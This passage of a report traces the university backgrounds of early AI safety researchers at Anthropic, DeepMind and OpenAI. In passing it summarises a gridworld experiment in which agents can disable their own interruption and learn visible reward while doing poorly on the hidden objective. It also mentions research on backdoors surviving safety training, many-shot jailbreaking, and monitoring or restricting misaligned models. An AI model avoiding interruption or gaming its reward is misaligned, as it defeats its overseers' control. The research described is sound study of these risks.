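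Any ranking is provisional because of the missing data. Berkeley's share of the 25 by doctoral origin could be anywhere from 0% to 68%, and Stanford's from 4% to 72%. As at OpenAI, the known degrees belong mostly to public figures. Six of the seven people with known education are founders, so the table describes Anthropic's leadership much better than its staff.

### Physicists and neuroscientists

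Three of the four confirmed doctorates are in physics, one is in computational neuroscience (the use of mathematical models to study the brain), and none is in computer science. Amodei's counts as physics, although his thesis was about neural circuits.

Weaker evidence adds three more people to the same two fields:

- Henighan's doctorate was in physics, if the directory entry is right.
- Bai had been a postdoc in theoretical high-energy physics at Caltech, according to LLMpeople's *Yuntao Bai*, an online directory of AI researchers. A postdoc implies a doctorate, but the entry doesn't help with where he earned it.
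- Olsson left a doctorate in computational neuroscience to become a research engineer at Google Brain, as 80,000 Hours reports in an episode with her as a guest. The university is unknown here.

That makes five physicists and two neuroscientists. Askell is a philosopher, though her degrees are among the unknowns.

If half of Anthropic's early staff with doctoral training had come from computer science, the chance that seven of them picked at random would all come from other fields would be (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128. With only the four confirmed doctorates, the chance is 1 in 16, which is much weaker evidence. These seven also weren't picked at random, and at least two of them knew each other before working in AI. Several of the staff whose backgrounds are unknown could still be computer scientists, but it would be surprising if computer science were the usual background of the people at the top.

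The work seems to have suited physicists. Much of the alignment paper measures how some quantity changes as models get larger, in the style of the scaling research that Kaplan and McCandlish had led at OpenAI. The interpretability paper rewrites a language model as a sum of simpler mathematical terms, and Olsson's work on it included characterising dozens of individual neurons. The fit may be partly because physicists founded the company and probably chose problems they knew how to approach.

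The Stanford degrees held by McCandlish, Amodei and Kaplan are not evidence that Stanford's AI groups trained Anthropic's safety staff. McCandlish has the only confirmed Stanford doctorate in this group, and in 2012 he described his interests as particles, string theory, gravity and the early universe. Amodei and Kaplan left Stanford with undergraduate degrees, Kaplan's in physics and mathematics.

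Computer science departments do appear in the any-degree count. Ganguli took his first degree in one at Berkeley, and Brown's M.Eng. at MIT combined computer science with brain and cognitive sciences. Both learned programming and engineering in these departments early in their training, but neither went on to a doctorate in computer science. A ranking of doctoral programmes in machine learning would have been a poor guide to where Anthropic's first safety researchers came from.

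### Inherited and new staff

At least 12 of the 25 authors had worked at OpenAI. Six of them are Anthropic founders, and Henighan came directly from OpenAI's safety team in January 2021. Danny Hernandez had also worked at OpenAI, and he discussed the Foresight subteam's findings in an interview with Arden Koehler (*Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*). Olsson worked at OpenAI and then Google Brain before joining Anthropic. Mann and Askell co-wrote OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, and Joseph co-wrote its 2021 paper on Codex, a model that writes code.

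Removing the former OpenAI staff leaves 13 people, although one or two of those may also have spent time at OpenAI. Stanford falls from three people to none when counting any degree, and from one to none when counting only doctorates, because everyone in the group with a confirmed Stanford degree had worked at OpenAI. Berkeley still has its one first degree and NYU its one doctorate, both held by Ganguli.

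I would not conclude from this that Anthropic stopped hiring from Stanford once it recruited for itself.

The doctoral origins of 11 of the 13 are unknown, so Stanford's and Berkeley's shares of the new staff could each be anywhere from 0% to 85%. Ganguli came to Anthropic from a job at Stanford, which the rules exclude. It is clearer that the founders' Stanford degrees are some evidence of who was at OpenAI by 2020, but very little evidence of how Anthropic recruited.

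The degrees of the staff Anthropic inherited from OpenAI also fill gaps in OpenAI's own roster. Another gap is filled by the 80,000 Hours episode with Olsson, which also featured Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI's Reflection subteam. Ziegler had dropped out of a Stanford doctorate in machine learning before joining OpenAI, and unfinished doctorates count here. With him and McCandlish added, Stanford is the doctoral origin of three of OpenAI's 23 people and Berkeley still of one, so the two are no longer tied. Counting any degree, Stanford now has five and MIT three. Fourteen of the 23 doctoral origins remain unknown.

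About half of Anthropic's core alignment and interpretability researchers seem to have come from OpenAI. In alignment, Kaplan, Askell and Mann had worked there, while Bai, Chen, Drain and Ganguli are among the 13 others. In interpretability, Olah and Olsson had worked at OpenAI, while Elhage and Nanda are among the others. OpenAI therefore had a strong influence on Anthropic's research as well as its management.

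### Did one university dominate interpretability?

No university can have awarded doctorates to more than two of the four members of the core interpretability group, whatever the missing records contain. Olah has no degree, and Nanda appears with him under "research without a PhD" in *Stacked non-linearities*, a post about unusual AI careers on a site for MIT Media Lab alumni. That leaves only Olsson and Elhage as possible doctorate holders.

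The any-degree count is less conclusive. Toronto has one confirmed member, Olah, who did not finish his studies there. The other three members' universities are unknown and could all be the same one. Even if none of the four attended Berkeley, the Wilson interval for its share would run from 0% to 49%.

The group's connection to earlier work at OpenAI is much clearer than its connection to any university. Olah had led the Clarity subteam's research on image-recognition networks, and Elhage and colleagues describe their paper as an attempt to do for language models what that research had done for vision. They thank Gabriel Goh, Nick Cammarata and Chelsea Voss, all listed as Clarity members, for support or comments.

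The division of labour also helps explain why doctorates were not essential. Olah discovered induction heads and wrote the first draft. Elhage built the small models and Garcon, a tool for inspecting what happens inside a model as it runs. Nanda worked on how attention heads combine and helped analyse the small models. In 2021 few people had experience studying the internals of language models, and someone who could write good tools and learn quickly could contribute to the research without training in it.

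## DeepMind's safety team in London

DeepMind set up a safety team in London in 2016, the year OpenAI made its first safety hires. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so the universities they attended overlap with those of OpenAI's staff. DeepMind recruited separately, so its early staff provide new evidence. They also worked much closer to Oxford and Cambridge than to Berkeley and Stanford, so a high share of graduates from either Californian university would be hard to attribute to location.

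Only three of the 11 people on the early roster of DeepMind's London safety team have a known doctoral institution: one at Berkeley, one at the Australian National University and one at a Swiss research institute. The records checked so far connect none of the 11 to Oxford, Cambridge or Stanford.

### Legg and the first team

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and was leading its safety work by 2017. As chief scientist, he also supervised recruitment at that time, according to the encyclopedia article *Shane Legg*, which cites a 2017 profile.

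Legg met Demis Hassabis, another of the founders, in 2009 at University College London (UCL), where Legg was a postdoc. According to TEDAI's conference biography, *Shane Legg*, he is an alumnus of the University of Waikato in New Zealand and took his doctorate at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research (IDSIA) in Switzerland, with a thesis on how to define machine intelligence formally. The counting rules exclude his time at UCL because it was a job. UCL also isn't one of the eight universities, so a recruit with a UCL doctorate would appear in the tables only under "other universities".

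Most of the names on the early roster come from two papers. The first, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), presents a set of small test worlds that illustrate eight safety problems in reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Each world is a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells. The agent sees its reward, but the researchers score it with a second function, hidden from the agent, that captures what they actually want.

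In one of these worlds, the agent's path to its goal runs through a cell with a 50% chance of halting it for the rest of the episode. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a longer path to step on a button. Pressing the button earns the most reward on average, but the researchers want the agent to leave it alone. They tried two standard learning methods, A2C and Rainbow. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden score in the worlds where the two differed.

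The second paper, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), set out a research plan for extending reward modelling to tasks too complex for users to judge on their own. Agents already trained this way would help the user evaluate the next agent. The plan assumes that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate a result than to produce it. OpenAI's Reflection subteam later applied reward modelling to summaries. The paper cites Christiano's work, so DeepMind and OpenAI were probably looking for similar skills.

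### The early roster

The 2017 paper has eight authors, all of whom worked at DeepMind. The 2018 paper adds Vishal Maini, and DeepMind's recruiting in spring 2022 adds Zachary Kenton and Rohin Shah. DeepMind then had two safety teams, Alignment and Scalable Alignment. The teams presented a 2021 paper by Kenton and others on aligning language agents as their own work, and sent applicants to careers advice by Shah, who now leads the combined team.

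| Person | Source for the roster | Doctoral origin | Other degrees | Author of the 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 2017 and 2018 papers | IDSIA | Waikato | Yes |
| Tom Everitt | 2017 and 2018 papers | ANU* | Not checked | Yes |
| Jan Leike | 2017 and 2018 papers | Not checked | Not checked | No |
| Miljan Martic | 2017 and 2018 papers | Not checked | Not checked | No |
| Victoria Krakovna | 2017 paper | Not checked | Not checked | Yes |
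| Pedro Ortega | 2017 paper | Not checked | Not checked | No |
| Andrew Lefrancq | 2017 paper | Not checked | Not checked | No |
| Laurent Orseau | 2017 paper | Not checked | Not checked | No |
| Vishal Maini | 2018 paper | Not checked | Not checked | No |
| Zachary Kenton | 2022 recruiting | Not checked | Not checked | Yes |
| Rohin Shah | 2022 recruiting | Berkeley | Not checked | Yes |

The asterisk marks a judgement call about Everitt. Leike and colleagues list him under both DeepMind and ANU in 2017 but don't say what he did at ANU. He was most likely still working on a doctorate there, so he counts for ANU here, but a stricter reading would list his university as unknown.

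David Krueger is not on the roster because it includes only employees, and he worked on the 2018 paper as an intern from Mila. If interns counted, Mila would probably account for one of 12 people, or 8%.

It is harder to tell whether Geoffrey Irving was a member of Scalable Alignment. Debate, the method he presented in his OpenAI talk, was central to the team's plans by 2022, and the team listed a paper he co-wrote that year among its work. But it said that its papers involved extensive collaboration with other DeepMind teams, so authorship alone doesn't establish membership. He is already on OpenAI's roster, so leaving him out here doesn't change a combined total.

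One of the 11 people (9%) has a doctorate from Berkeley, and two (18%) have doctorates from universities outside the eight. Counting any degree gives the same figures because hardly anyone's earlier degrees have been traced. The other eight people's doctorates are unchecked, so Berkeley's share could be anywhere from 9% to 82%, and Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford could each have anywhere from 0% to 73%. If the roster drew only on the two papers, Berkeley would have no confirmed member.

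The roster is also incomplete. By August 2024 the team had 30 to 50 members, depending on who is counted. It had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024. Those growth rates suggest that it had about 16 to 26 people at the end of 2022. The 11 people on the roster would be 42% to 69% of that, or less if some of them had already left.

The two doctorates from outside the eight may not be independent. Leike and colleagues cite a 2007 article by Legg and Marcus Hutter, a theorist of idealised intelligent agents, and a 2018 article by Everitt and Hutter. Having a co-author in common suggests that Legg and Everitt belonged to the same small research community, and DeepMind may have hired from that community more than from any particular university. That would be another case of the problem of friends recruiting friends, here apparently from Switzerland and Australia.

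Oxford had a connection to DeepMind that neither count includes. A 2016 paper by Orseau, of DeepMind, and Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford, raised the question of how to build an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption. The collaboration supplied ideas but, on the evidence here, no staff.

### The team in 2025

The best recent list of the team's staff is the author list of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a long statement of the team's plans. The paper describes two lines of defence against a misaligned model. The first is to train the model well, partly by using AI to help people supervise it. The second is to limit the damage if training fails, by monitoring the model and restricting its access, as a company would with an employee it didn't trust.

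The paper has 30 authors. Shah is first, followed by 23 core contributors in alphabetical order and six others, including Legg. All of them did the work at Google DeepMind, although Vladimir Mikulik had since left. The list is broader than "safety staff" as defined here, because the paper also covers computer security and the deliberate misuse of AI. One author, Allan Dafoe, led his own governance team.

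Five of the early 11 (Everitt, Kenton, Krakovna, Legg and Shah) are on the recent author list. Only three of the nine people from the 2017 and 2018 papers are on it, so the founding team makes up a tenth of the list. The other six may have left or worked on other things.

Each cell in the next table gives two numbers of people, the first based on where they earned their doctorates and the second on where they earned any degree. The last column covers the team's four leaders in early 2025: Dafoe, Anca Dragan, Dave Orr and Shah.

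| University | Early roster | 2025 authors | Leaders in early 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Berkeley | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Stanford | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Oxford | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Cambridge | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| MIT, NYU, Toronto and Mila | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Other universities | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 1 / 1 |
| No doctorate | 0 / – | 1 / – | 0 / – |
| Unknown | 8 / 8 | 25 / 26 | 2 / 2 |
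| People | 11 | 30 | 4 |

Berkeley doctorates are confirmed for 9% of the early roster and 3% of the 2025 authors, but far too many records are missing to conclude that Berkeley's share fell. Its true share in 2025 could be as high as 87%.

Doctorates may also be becoming a less useful guide to the team's makeup. In 2022 the team said that research scientists didn't strictly need one, but that it didn't expect to see suitable candidates without one. By early 2025 it had dropped that caveat. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, write that there is "no one 'type'" they want, and put more weight on how productive applicants are with AI coding agents.

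Author lists also go out of date quickly. Kanchwala (2026), in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, reported in September that two Google DeepMind researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, had resigned over the pace of AI development and its risks, though neither is among the 30 authors.

### Interpretability

There is no early list of who worked on interpretability at DeepMind. Leike and colleagues left interpretability out of the test environments in "AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017) because it was hard to represent in a gridworld. "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) treats it as one of five ways to build trust in an agent. In 2022 it was still one of many projects on the Alignment team, which planned to develop tools "along similar lines as Anthropic's work".

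*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) names Neel Nanda, an Anthropic alumnus, as the leader of the current group. He was one of the four core researchers on Anthropic's first interpretability paper. Arthur Conmy, another of the 2025 authors, took charge of a subteam to apply interpretability to Google's products. Conmy's degrees have not been checked.

Two people are too few to support a ranking of universities, but they fit a pattern seen at the other labs. Chris Olah moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and continued his interpretability research there, and Nanda went from Anthropic to Google DeepMind. Both labs got their interpretability leaders from another lab, and neither leader had a doctorate.

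The group used to concentrate on sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, but the results on practical tasks were mostly disappointing. Shah and Farquhar report that it has since moved most of its effort to other work, including probes, simple detectors that check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Some of that work is now part of the safeguards on Google's Gemini models.

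### Who worked in London and who in California

The early team can represent London in a comparison based on distance. In 2022 both safety teams required new staff to work from the London office for part of the week and expected people from abroad to move. The team acknowledged that it lost some good candidates this way, but company policy did not allow remote work. DeepMind helped with visas, and one member who had been through the process estimated that it took five to ten hours of effort.

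No document lists the office of each person on the roster, and Everitt's second affiliation in 2017 was in Canberra. But none of the 11 has a stated post in California. Google employed people in California who worked on safety before 2023, including Amodei before he joined OpenAI, but they belonged to Google Brain and aren't on DeepMind's roster.

The team has recently been split between London and the San Francisco Bay Area. By early 2025 it was offering jobs in San Francisco, Mountain View and London, and possibly New York. Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), an advertisement for the American posts, lists San Francisco, Mountain View and New York. Farquhar and Shah expect most people to be most productive in San Francisco or London. Mountain View is about 10 km from Stanford.

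There is no public record of which of the 30 authors work in California. Dragan probably does, since she is on leave from a post at Berkeley, but that is a guess. If the 2025 list contains many Berkeley and Stanford graduates, some of them might work near their old departments, so it would be a mistake to assume they had all moved to Britain to join the lab.

### Leadership and headcount

Berkeley looks much more important among the team's leaders than in the count of its staff. Underline's speaker profile of Anca Dragan lists her as an associate professor at Berkeley, on leave to head AI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind. Her organisation includes staff who train the current Gemini models to behave safely, as well as an alignment and interpretability research group led by Shah, who has a Berkeley doctorate.

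Legg still has a senior role. TEDAI describes him as leading the technical safety team, but this is probably an older or looser use of the title, since he was the team's executive sponsor in 2025. He also leads a council that reviews extreme risks, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*.

Only Shah counts for Berkeley under the rules. Dragan took a bachelor's degree in computer science at Jacobs University Bremen and a doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon, according to her own biography on Coursalytics' *Anca Dragan*. Her connection to Berkeley is her job there, and according to Edge she helped found its AI research laboratory and was a co-principal investigator at its Center for Human-Compatible AI. Of the four leaders in early 2025, one has a doctorate from Berkeley and one from Carnegie Mellon, and the other two have not been checked. If faculty posts also counted,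 at least two of the four would have a Berkeley connection.

A university could plausibly matter through a few leaders, since a leader affects far more research than a single recruit does. Safety staff at Google DeepMind mostly choose their own projects, but they have to persuade Shah that a project could plausibly make AI safer. In 2025 he guessed that his views accounted for about half of the team's priorities, but stressed that he had made the number up. 80,000 Hours introduced him in 2026 as one of the more influential people to come out of the field.

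Leaders also shape who enters the field. Shah and Farquhar report that the team has advised on more than 70 pieces of outside research in two years, and that many of the people it advised now work on safety at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. If Berkeley helped to form the people who run this programme, it could influence hundreds of careers in a way that would not appear in a count of degrees.

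But two appointments are very little to go on. Suppose a tenth of the people senior enough for these jobs have some connection to Berkeley, through either a degree or a post. The chance that at least two of four leaders would have one is

1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 5%

That is less surprising than it looks, because two leaders from Stanford or Oxford would have attracted the same attention. If each of the eight universities had connections to a tenth of the candidates, and no candidate had connections to more than one, the chance that at least two of the four leaders would be connected to the same university is about 40%.

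The two careers may not be independent either. According to *Anca Dragan*, an automatically compiled Humantic AI profile, she joined Berkeley's faculty in 2015 and Google DeepMind in January 2024. Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours interview, says Shah has worked on AI safety since 2017, so the two probably overlapped at Berkeley.

The timing weakens any larger claim for Berkeley, because the team was about eight years old when Dragan arrived, and Legg had been leading its work long before Shah did. If a leader's background were enough to credit a university with a safety team, IDSIA, the Swiss institute where Legg did his PhD, would have the strongest claim to DeepMind's, but it is not usually described as a main source of AI safety staff.

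The team's research shows no clear sign of a Berkeley influence. Shah and Farquhar report that most of the team's effort on supervising very capable models still goes into versions of debate. Irving had worked on debate at OpenAI, and it was central to Scalable Alignment's plans in 2022. The team moved away from sparse autoencoders after disappointing experiments. Dragan's academic work on how machines can learn what people want would fit the team's interests well, but so did the plan for reward modelling that DeepMind published in 2018, more than five years before she joined.

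Hiring records would be a better test. If Berkeley's influence came through senior staff from Berkeley, the university's share of new recruits should have risen after they took charge, especially in London, where proximity to Berkeley can't explain a rise. Checking this would require each recruit's degree, start date and office, but this report has none of these for most of the 2025 authors.

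## Later hires and the professors from NYU, Toronto and elsewhere

OpenAI announced a safety team called Superalignment in July 2023 and dissolved it the following year. The team's job was to find ways for people to control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Anyone it hired joined after the cut-off for early staff, so its members' degrees could show whether OpenAI kept recruiting from the same universities after releasing ChatGPT.

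The team's best roster comes from a paper published that December. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a supervisor can get good work out of a model that is better at the task than the supervisor is. They used a weak model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They trained a small language model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. They also trained the large model on correct answers to find its ceiling. Their main measure was the share of the gap that the large model closed:

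share recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 recovered roughly that share on language tasks when supervised by a model about as able as GPT-2. Encouraging the student to make confident predictions raised the share to nearly 80%. The method did much worse at reward modelling, which OpenAI's Reflection subteam had used for summaries. Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that training on human feedback will probably work poorly for superhuman models unless researchers improve it.

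### The Superalignment roster

The paper has 12 authors, all at OpenAI. According to a note, it was a joint project of the Superalignment Generalization team, and ten of the 12 were primary authors. The other two are Jan Leike, who led Superalignment, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. The list therefore covers one part of Superalignment and two senior people, and the rest of Superalignment may have had quite different backgrounds.

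| Superalignment authors | Doctoral origin | Any degree |
|---|---:|---:|
| Confirmed at one of the eight universities | 0 | 0 |
| Confirmed elsewhere | 0 | 0 |
| Not checked | 12 | 12 |

The table can't show whether the early mix lasted. Sutskever is well known to have been a doctoral student of deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at Toronto, so a thesis record would almost certainly link one of the 12 authors (8%) to Toronto. Anywhere from none to all of the other 11 could still be from Berkeley or Stanford.

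The names are more informative about careers. Jeff Wu had been a member of Reflection, and Leike is an author of both papers used for DeepMind's early roster, so at least two of the 12 were early safety staff at OpenAI or another lab. Collin Burns had already published a method for discovering what a language model knows, a problem closely related to one that Paul Christiano and others set out in 2022. OpenAI may have noticed that research before it looked at where Burns had studied, but the paper doesn't explain why OpenAI hired anyone.

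According to Machine Brief, the team's leaders both left in the same week of May 2024, Sutskever to start another company, Safe Superintelligence, and Leike to join Anthropic. Leike has therefore worked at all three labs in this comparison.

A more recent OpenAI roster would be harder to define. *Hello World*, the first post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, describes safety research as work shared by many teams, although the company still has dedicated safety teams. A single paper from 2025 or 2026 would probably cover a smaller share of the relevant staff than the summarization paper did in 2020. The counts for OpenAI and Anthropic stop in 2023, so only Google DeepMind has a more recent roster, and most of the degrees on it are unknown too.

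### Sam Bowman and the NYU connection

Labs also recruit professors, who may bring other people with them. The best-documented case is Sam Bowman, an associate professor at NYU who studies language models. He was spending the 2022–23 academic year on sabbatical at Anthropic, according to AISafety.info's *What is Sam Bowman researching?*. Bowman later described an extended leave from 2022 "through at least 2025", during which he led a group working on alignment and evaluation. Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman* still listed him as on leave at Anthropic in September 2026, more than four years into a sabbatical planned for one.

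Sam Bowman's page on The Org, an anonymous directory, lists June 2022 as his start date at Anthropic. That is weak evidence for the month, but Bowman's own page confirms the year. He therefore belongs with Anthropic's early staff, although he joined after publication of the two papers used to list them.

Bowman earned his doctorate at Stanford, though most people would think of him as an NYU recruit. He finished it in 2016 under Chris Potts and Chris Manning, with a thesis on early neural network models for text. Adding him to Anthropic's 25 authors gives Stanford two confirmed doctorates out of 26 (8%) and leaves NYU with one, Deep Ganguli's. The number of people with any Stanford degree rises from three to four.

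Bowman also raises Stanford's count of confirmed degrees among staff who had never worked at OpenAI, from none of 13 people to one of 14. Stanford's true share could still be almost anything, because the degrees of most of the others are unknown. His hiring is some evidence that Anthropic reached Stanford-trained researchers on its own, in this case by way of a job in New York.

### Grosse and Duvenaud

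Roger Grosse also counts for a university other than the one that employs him. His University of Toronto page lists him as an associate professor there and a member of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. According to the Vector Institute's *Roger Grosse*, he earned an undergraduate degree in symbolic systems and a master's in computer science at Stanford, then a doctorate at MIT, and did a postdoc at Toronto. He counts for MIT by doctorate and for both MIT and Stanford by any degree. Neither count credits him to Toronto, because the rules exclude postdoctoral and faculty posts.

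Grosse's dates are less clear than Bowman's. He was first author of an Anthropic paper in 2023, and his 2024 fellow profile from Schmidt Sciences, *Roger Grosse*, lists both posts. An undated Vector Institute profile lists him as on leave. None of these records shows him at Anthropic by the end of 2022, so he counts as a later hire.

David Duvenaud, another Toronto professor, has also worked at Anthropic. His dates there and his degrees haven't been checked, so he can't yet be assigned to either period or to any university.

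The 2023 paper "Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" suggests what Anthropic gained from Grosse. It estimates which training examples did most to produce a given output, by calculating how giving one example slightly more weight in training would change the model's parameters and therefore the output. The calculation involves inverting a matrix of second derivatives with a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, that means a billion rows and columns, so researchers need a good approximation. The Vector Institute lists efficient approximations of this kind among Grosse's research interests. Few research groups specialised in them, so a lab that wanted this expertise would have had few people to approach.

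Grosse, Juhan Bae and Cem Anil have asterisks beside their names on the influence functions paper. Anil's University of Toronto page lists this and other Anthropic papers, including one on hidden "backdoor" behaviour that survives safety training. "Many-shot jailbreaking", another paper that Grosse wrote with Anthropic staff, names Anil first. The influence functions paper also has four co-authors from Anthropic's 2021 papers: Nelson Elhage, Nicholas Joseph, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan.

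### How a professor might bring in others

If professors act as a recruitment route, the process probably begins when a professor takes leave from a university to start or lead a research group at a lab. Former students and collaborators would then hear about the work, and some would apply or get an invitation. The lab would then have several people from one university, although the professor may have trained somewhere else.

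Professors' leave to work at AI labs is well documented. Fortune (2025) reported that before ChatGPT's release, corporate labs such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind often let established academics keep their university posts at least part-time. Some professors told Fortune that joint posts are as common as ever, while one at NYU thought competition for talent had made them rarer. Bowman is on full leave, but Grosse's Toronto page lists both of his posts.

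Bowman's work leading a group is well documented, and he describes doing it from 2022 onwards. Grosse's title is "member of technical staff", which doesn't show that he managed anyone, since Anthropic gives it to many employees. But judging by the influence functions paper, he led at least one project.

There is much less evidence for the recruitment that is supposed to follow. Bowman's NYU page for prospective students and others, *Advising and Admissions*, has a section headed "Anthropic Referrals and Career Advice". He presumably wrote it because people were asking him for referrals, so the route existed, but the section doesn't show that anyone from NYU got a job that way. Anil's papers with Grosse are better evidence because they connect a particular person at Toronto to Anthropic, but they don't show who approached whom, or whether Anil was then an employee, an intern or an outside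 collaborator.

A student might also have joined a lab first and persuaded a former supervisor to follow, or a lab might have hired both because it was already interested in their subject. Start dates would separate these cases. If the professor recruited the students, most of them should have joined after the professor did, and the lab should have hired more students from that professor's group than from similar groups at other universities. This report has only Bowman's start date for NYU and Toronto.

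Max Kaufmann, one of Grosse's doctoral students at Toronto, is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, a different lab from Grosse's. He works there on monitoring models' written reasoning. He already had a record in safety before Toronto, having helped to found the UK government's AI Safety Institute and worked as a research intern at Berkeley after a first degree at Cambridge. He is not on the rosters because he is a visitor. If Google DeepMind hired him, he would count for Toronto by doctoral origin, and for both Toronto and Cambridge by any degree.

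Professors at labs also meet candidates outside their universities. The MATS page *Sam Bowman* lists him as a mentor in the programme, which pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced ones. Someone who reached Anthropic that way might never have been to NYU. The count of degrees would attribute the hire to the person's old university, although the introduction came from MATS.

A professor's leave can also shrink the supply of students. Bowman wrote on his page that he was not recruiting students for 2023–24 or 2024–25, and he sent applicants to other members of NYU's Alignment Research Group. Grosse, however, was taking new graduate students, according to University of Toronto's *Graduate Students*. The NYU group was still active in July 2026, when NYU (2026) announced that the group had joined a Microsoft programme for testing AI models. The announcement still named Bowman among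 the group's leaders, though his own page gives his time leading it as 2022 to 2024. If both universities send more safety staff to the labs, Toronto may do so more through Grosse, who divides his time, and NYU more through the colleagues Bowman left behind.

### Why Toronto and Mila are hard to find

Neither Toronto nor Mila has a confirmed doctorate on any of the early rosters, although Hinton at Toronto and Yoshua Bengio, who founded Mila, led much of the research that made neural networks the main approach to AI. If experience in deep learning were what mattered, both should be near the top of these lists. Toronto's only entry is Chris Olah, who didn't finish his undergraduate degree there. Mila's nearest case is David Krueger, who isn't counted because he was an intern at DeepMind.

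Missing records could explain all of this. The early rosters of the three labs contain 54 different people, including Bowman, and the doctoral university is known for only 11 of them. If those 11 were a random sample, the Wilson interval for a university with none of them would run from 0% to 26%. Toronto could therefore have trained a quarter of the safety staff with doctorates and still not appear among the 11. The real uncertainty is greater because the 11 are not a random sample.

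Mila may also be easier to miss than a university. It awards no degrees, so a short biography may name only the university that granted the person's degree.

If the shortage is real, it may be partly because of when researchers became interested in safety. In the Future of Life Institute's *Roger Grosse*, written while he was an assistant professor, Grosse says that his research had so far been mainly about understanding and improving neural networks, and that he intended to focus on safety as much as he could. Students in his group before that change would have learned deep learning but not necessarily alignment. If other Toronto groups changed at a similar time, the university's graduates would appear among later hires but hardly at all among those from 2016 to 2020.

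Anthropic's early hiring is evidence against that explanation. Its first researchers included several physicists and a neuroscientist, who had not studied alignment as students either. If Anthropic was willing to hire a string theorist, it had no obvious reason to pass over a Toronto graduate who already knew how to train neural networks.

Perhaps the graduates of Toronto and Mila had better options. A new PhD with expertise in deep learning could join almost any AI company and work on making models more capable, and safety teams were a tiny part of the market. Sutskever's career fits this explanation, because he co-founded OpenAI in 2015 but appears on a safety roster only in 2023. If the explanation is right, Toronto and Mila graduates should appear often on the labs' papers about building models and rarely on their safety papers. If they are equally rare on both, something else is keeping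 them away, such as distance or competing employers in Canada.

Missing records are the explanation that requires the fewest assumptions, because a few more thesis records could bring either university level with Berkeley. If the shortage is real, the most plausible explanation is that people had better options, though the evidence for this is mostly one famous career.

### The professors who left in 2026

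Professors' moves to AI companies became much more visible in 2026. At a press conference after winning the top prize in mathematics, Jacob Tsimerman, who is on leave from Toronto, announced that he would soon start in OpenAI's safety division (Tiku, 2026, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*). His appointment is clearly about safety, but most of the others in the news were either not about safety or announced without saying what the person would do.

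| Professor | University post | Lab | Work at the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Tsimerman | Toronto, mathematics | OpenAI | Safety |
| Ben Levinstein | Illinois, philosophy | Anthropic | Not stated |
| Maissam Barkeshli | Not checked | Anthropic | Not stated |
| Rahul Jain | Southern California | Google DeepMind | Not stated |
| Jelani Nelson | Berkeley, computer science | Anthropic | Training new models |
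| Chad Jones | Stanford, economics | Anthropic | Economics |
| Anton Korinek | Virginia, economics | Anthropic | Economics |
| Alexander Imas | Chicago, economics | Google | Economics |

One of these eight appointments is confirmed as safety work. Even if the three with unstated roles were also safety jobs, the total would be four. Levinstein is the most likely of the three to have a safety job, since he works on decision theory and the philosophy of AI. Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026) reported that he would leave Illinois permanently after a leave at Anthropic. Jain had been studying reinforcement learning for small open models, which could lead to many kinds of job.

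*他们为什么都去了 AI Lab？* (Koutian Wu, 2026) places Nelson, the chair of Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences, on the team that does the initial training of Anthropic's models. His move looks like strong evidence of a connection between Berkeley and Anthropic, but it doesn't show that Berkeley supplies safety staff. The person appointed from Stanford is an economist. The only confirmed safety recruit on this list came from Toronto, not Berkeley or Stanford.

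The list covers only professors whom journalists found interesting, which favours prizewinners and department heads. It also leaves out moves to other companies. For example, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of Illinois went to Meta, according to *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, 张's account of The Information's reporting.

A rough count by The Atlantic found at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. The count isn't limited to professors who left universities in 2026 or to those who work on safety. If one in eight worked on safety, as in the table, that would be about ten people, but the table's eight newsworthy cases are a poor basis for an estimate.

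The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* reports that Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found 211 AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, or about 14 a year. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded startups. The Atlantic's newer tally includes other disciplines and isn't limited to one year, so comparing the two would not give a growth rate.

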